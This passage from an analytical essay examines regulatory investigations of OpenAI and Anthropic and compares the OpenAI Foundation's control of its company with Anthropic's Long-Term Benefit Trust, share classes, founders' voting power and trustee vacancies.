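The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry reported the investigation on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from both companies (Curi, *Scoop*, Axios, 2026).

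Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises details from a single unnamed source. Each demand to the two companies was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI organisations. The agency uses such demands to help decide whether to sue, so they are not a finding that either company broke the law.

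The FTC can penalise a company for deceiving customers about safety, but it has no general power to enforce a charity's purpose, and its authority over nonprofits is limited. It could act if OpenAI advertised safeguards it didn't use. If OpenAI announced that it was taking more risks to keep up with competitors, the FTC would have a much weaker case, even if the decision went against the mission.

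Other officials have pursued different complaints. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims including negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania joined a coalition seeking answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

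The *OpenAI Report Card* says that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into Altman's investments, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. A securities regulator would mainly try to protect investors, so it might force OpenAI to disclose a director's conflict of interest without asking whether the conflict had harmed the mission.

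### Sales are easier to police than daily decisions

Officials have been much better at blocking sales and securing fair prices than at supervising what a charity does from day to day. A sale is a single event that usually needs somebody's consent, and the parties often have to announce it in advance. California, for example, would get 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI, during which an official could hire a valuer, write a letter or ask for an injunction. If the official succeeds, the charity keeps its property without anyone having to monitor it every week.

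An official has none of these advantages when reviewing a decision to keep testing a model. When OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026, no rule required them to tell Bonta. To review a decision like that in time, his office would need engineers, access to confidential systems and the confidence to overrule people who knew more about the model. He sued quickly by legal standards, but that was still four months after the attack.

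When officials intervene in how a charity is run, they usually change who is in charge or which procedures its directors follow. Delaware's attorney general helped replace the people who controlled the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Pennsylvania later negotiated limits on Hershey trustees' pay and terms of office, after complaints about matters including the trust's purchase of a golf course. These changes can improve later decisions, but the attorney general still leaves them to the board.

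California's lawsuit could go further if it ends in a settlement or court order that imposes continuing duties. These could require OpenAI to report every loss of control within days and pay for an independent monitor with access to its test systems. The monitor could report to the attorney general and the Foundation's safety committee at the same time, so neither would have to rely on the company's managers to learn of a warning. Such terms would slow OpenAI somewhat and give the state the technical staff it lacks.

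## Does Anthropic's trust bind the company more firmly?

OpenAI's critics could turn to two attorneys general because a charity controls the company. Anthropic has never had a nonprofit owner. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation (PBC), with no cap on investors' profits. Its main safeguard for its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors through a special share with no claim on profits. The trustees are more independent of Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are of OpenAI, but they have less power over the company.

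### The 2023 design

Anthropic's case for the trust begins with people harmed by someone else's use of AI. They have no contract with the company and, unlike its customers, no chance to negotiate with it. Even at a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. In 2023 Anthropic said it had created "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but no money at stake. It expected the trust to concentrate on extreme risks and stay out of ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually supported each other.

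Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, explain how it worked in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. This gave the company time to correct mistakes before the trust had a majority.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who could have no financial interest in the company. The trustees would then choose their own successors for one-year terms, but had to consult the company's directors and chief executive first. They would receive advance notice of certain major actions and could ask for information, though Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

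Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve a goal instead of particular people, so somebody else must be able to enforce it. The 2023 agreement gave the right to enforce the trust to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither represents the public, whose interests the trust is supposed to protect.

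Most changes to the trust needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without them. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", because the trust was experimental and might go wrong. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki, one way of changing the trust without the trustees' consent required 85% of the votes from late 2025.

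Outsiders could not check most of these terms, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for more than three years. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, still described the trust as opaque on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published the agreement.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic published the agreement because it was about to sell shares to the public. The sale closed on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reported that it covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The buyers received one of the five classes of share described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

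| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
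| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Older accounts describe a board of five with three trust seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which uses the final prospectus, reports that the board now has seven seats and that the trust elects four. One of those four requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trust can be sure of only three seats, which is not a majority.

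According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, so to stop a decision they would usually need their directors to vote against it. Bilanz also describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which overstates its power.

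### What the founders control

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the new founders' share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The share gives the founders a majority of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of those three seats.

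Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, and that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reposted Reuters story.

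The trust's share does not expire, so the trust could outlast the founders' control by decades. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, reports that once the founders' share has gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders would then find it harder to quickly replace the directors they elect.

The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders therefore own about a tenth of Anthropic, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. If they accepted a decision that cost shareholders $1 billion, the trust would lose nothing, and the founders would lose about $100 million now, or about $20 million once they had given the shares away.

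This protects Anthropic well against its new shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of what the PBC form is meant to avoid. In his account, Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors may weigh other interests against the price, and no bidder can win a general shareholder vote without the founders' support.

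But the founders also run the company, and their share does not restrain them. They have spent years building Anthropic and face the same competitors as OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. If the founders come to believe that caution would make Anthropic lose, only the trust's directors could formally overrule them.

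### Who can overrule the trust?

The 2023 objection to the trust was that investors could remove its powers if enough of them agreed. The listing has made that much less likely, because outside shareholders now have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and Amazon and Google have none. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on some of the charter's protections through Class E shares, which have no financial value.

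When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff wanted him back and had to threaten to leave. If the directors appointed by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff wanted him back, they might be able to join the founders, including Amodei, in a formal vote to weaken the trust.

There is a reasonable argument for some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors, so outsiders would have no ordinary way to replace them if they became incompetent or reckless. Requiring the employees' support stops the founders from acting alone, and many employees presumably joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But employees own valuable shares and work for the founders, so they are far from neutral about whether the company should give up money.

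Shareholders who thought the trustees were neglecting their purpose would find it hard to sue. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an outside shareholder or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. Amazon, Google and the public benefit fund own about a third of the company in non-voting shares. That leaves up to 11 billion voting shares, so a group could need about 1.1 billion, nearly as many as in Anthropic's public offering. At $83 each, they would cost more than $90 billion.

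The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold. The founders can therefore sue over the trust much more easily than an investor who thinks the founders have too much influence over it.

### Empty seats

The trust's most visible weakness has been its slowness in filling seats. Jason Matheny, one of the first five trustees, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano left the following April. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, later criticized the trust for replacing neither of them. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

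Only one of the five original trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic issued its prospectus.

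Mowshowitz says the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees is mainly known for research on AI safety. A former central banker may be good at resisting pressure from an industry, and the trustees could hire safety experts. But they would need to rely heavily on those experts to tell whether Anthropic's assessment of a dangerous model was wrong.

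In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, which gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats. They lost that majority in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties.

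For more than four months, the trust was entitled to a board majority but didn't have one. If the board had split evenly over a release, Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote. There is no public sign that this happened. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but they couldn't know when they would need a majority, because the trust exists to act in rare emergencies.

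The trust has chosen mostly experienced executives and officials as directors. Besides Narasimhan, they include the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, which gives the trust's appointees a direct role in overseeing safety, but the committee has no known power to halt a release by itself.

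Because the trust has power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so one of the managers they oversee will hear of their choices in advance.

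### Has the trust held anything back?

Anthropic has given up some business. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity work. It also says in its registration statement that it chose not to develop image and video generators, despite their commercial appeal, so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

The limits on Mythos Preview are the better evidence that Anthropic gives up revenue for its mission, because the company restricted a finished product that customers wanted. The decision about image generators is harder to interpret, because a company short of computing power might make the same choice for purely commercial reasons, particularly if its other products earn more.

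Neither decision is good evidence about the trust, because managers appear to have made both. There is no public example of the trust or its directors delaying a release against the managers' wishes. A withdrawal ordered by a government would be equally poor evidence. The trust may have influenced managers in private, since they know it elects most of the board, but outsiders would find that influence almost impossible to measure.

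Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The trust has a direct say only if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly on the grounds that other companies' systems already pose similar risks, so its own would add relatively little. Sharma explains that the board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the risk report.

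This power is useful because any developer may be tempted to argue that a rival will release something equally dangerous, and trustees with no shares are better placed than managers to judge whether that is true. However, the power comes from a company policy. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The current version allows an argument based on what competitors are doing. The trust did not prevent that change, although the trustees may have agreed with it.

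Mowshowitz also concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced AI development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. There is a case for this, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But the trust's directors might then have to insist on a sacrifice that management has already said it doesn't intend to make.

### Can Anthropic afford a delay?

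Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, directors ask the chief financial officer what a 90-day delay would cost. The prospectus can be used for a rough estimate. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, falls due in the year after September 2026. That is around $17 billion every 90 days. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and it would continue selling its existing models during a delay.

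Anthropic could pay for a 90-day delay, and the listing has made this easier. A longer delay would be harder because the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years, and it probably can't meet them unless its revenue keeps growing. Some of the companies it will be paying are also large shareholders. Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4% after the offering, before a slight dilution. Neither can vote on general matters, but suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic receives financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that there is no evidence they have used those rights to pressure the company.

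Scholars were cautious in the days before the listing. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She asked whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their safeguards. Public benefit is also harder to measure than profit, so the company has a lot of freedom to judge its own success.

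### The trust and OpenAI's nonprofit

The two structures differ on almost every point that matters for control.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it elects | All | Four of seven, one with an extra approval |
| Separation from the company's board | Nine of its eleven directors sit on both | A separate body of trustees |
| Power over releases | A committee can halt them | Must approve some risk reports |
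| Stake in the company | About 22% | None |
| Outside supervision | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No charity regulator |
| Removal of its powers | Needs its own written approval | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's nonprofit binds its company more firmly than Anthropic's trust does. Its safety committee has asked for at least two delays, and the trust is not known to have done as much.

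The trust's advantage over the OpenAI Foundation is its independence. Its members don't sit on Anthropic's board, and they lose nothing if the company's shares fall, whereas the foundation shares directors with OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. If both bodies had the same powers, the trustees would probably find it easier to use them. But they know less about the company than its directors do, and Anthropic can refuse some of their requests for information.

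Because the trust owns nothing, it also has no money for its mission. Anthropic's public benefit fund, which held shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price, is separate from the trust. The OpenAI Foundation can use its shares to pay for grants. Owning them makes the foundation a less impartial judge of a profitable release, but also less likely to damage the company carelessly.

Outside supervision may matter most if somebody tries to dismantle either structure. California's attorney general could go to court if the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up control. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, so if the founders and employees voted to weaken it, no public official would have the job of defending it.
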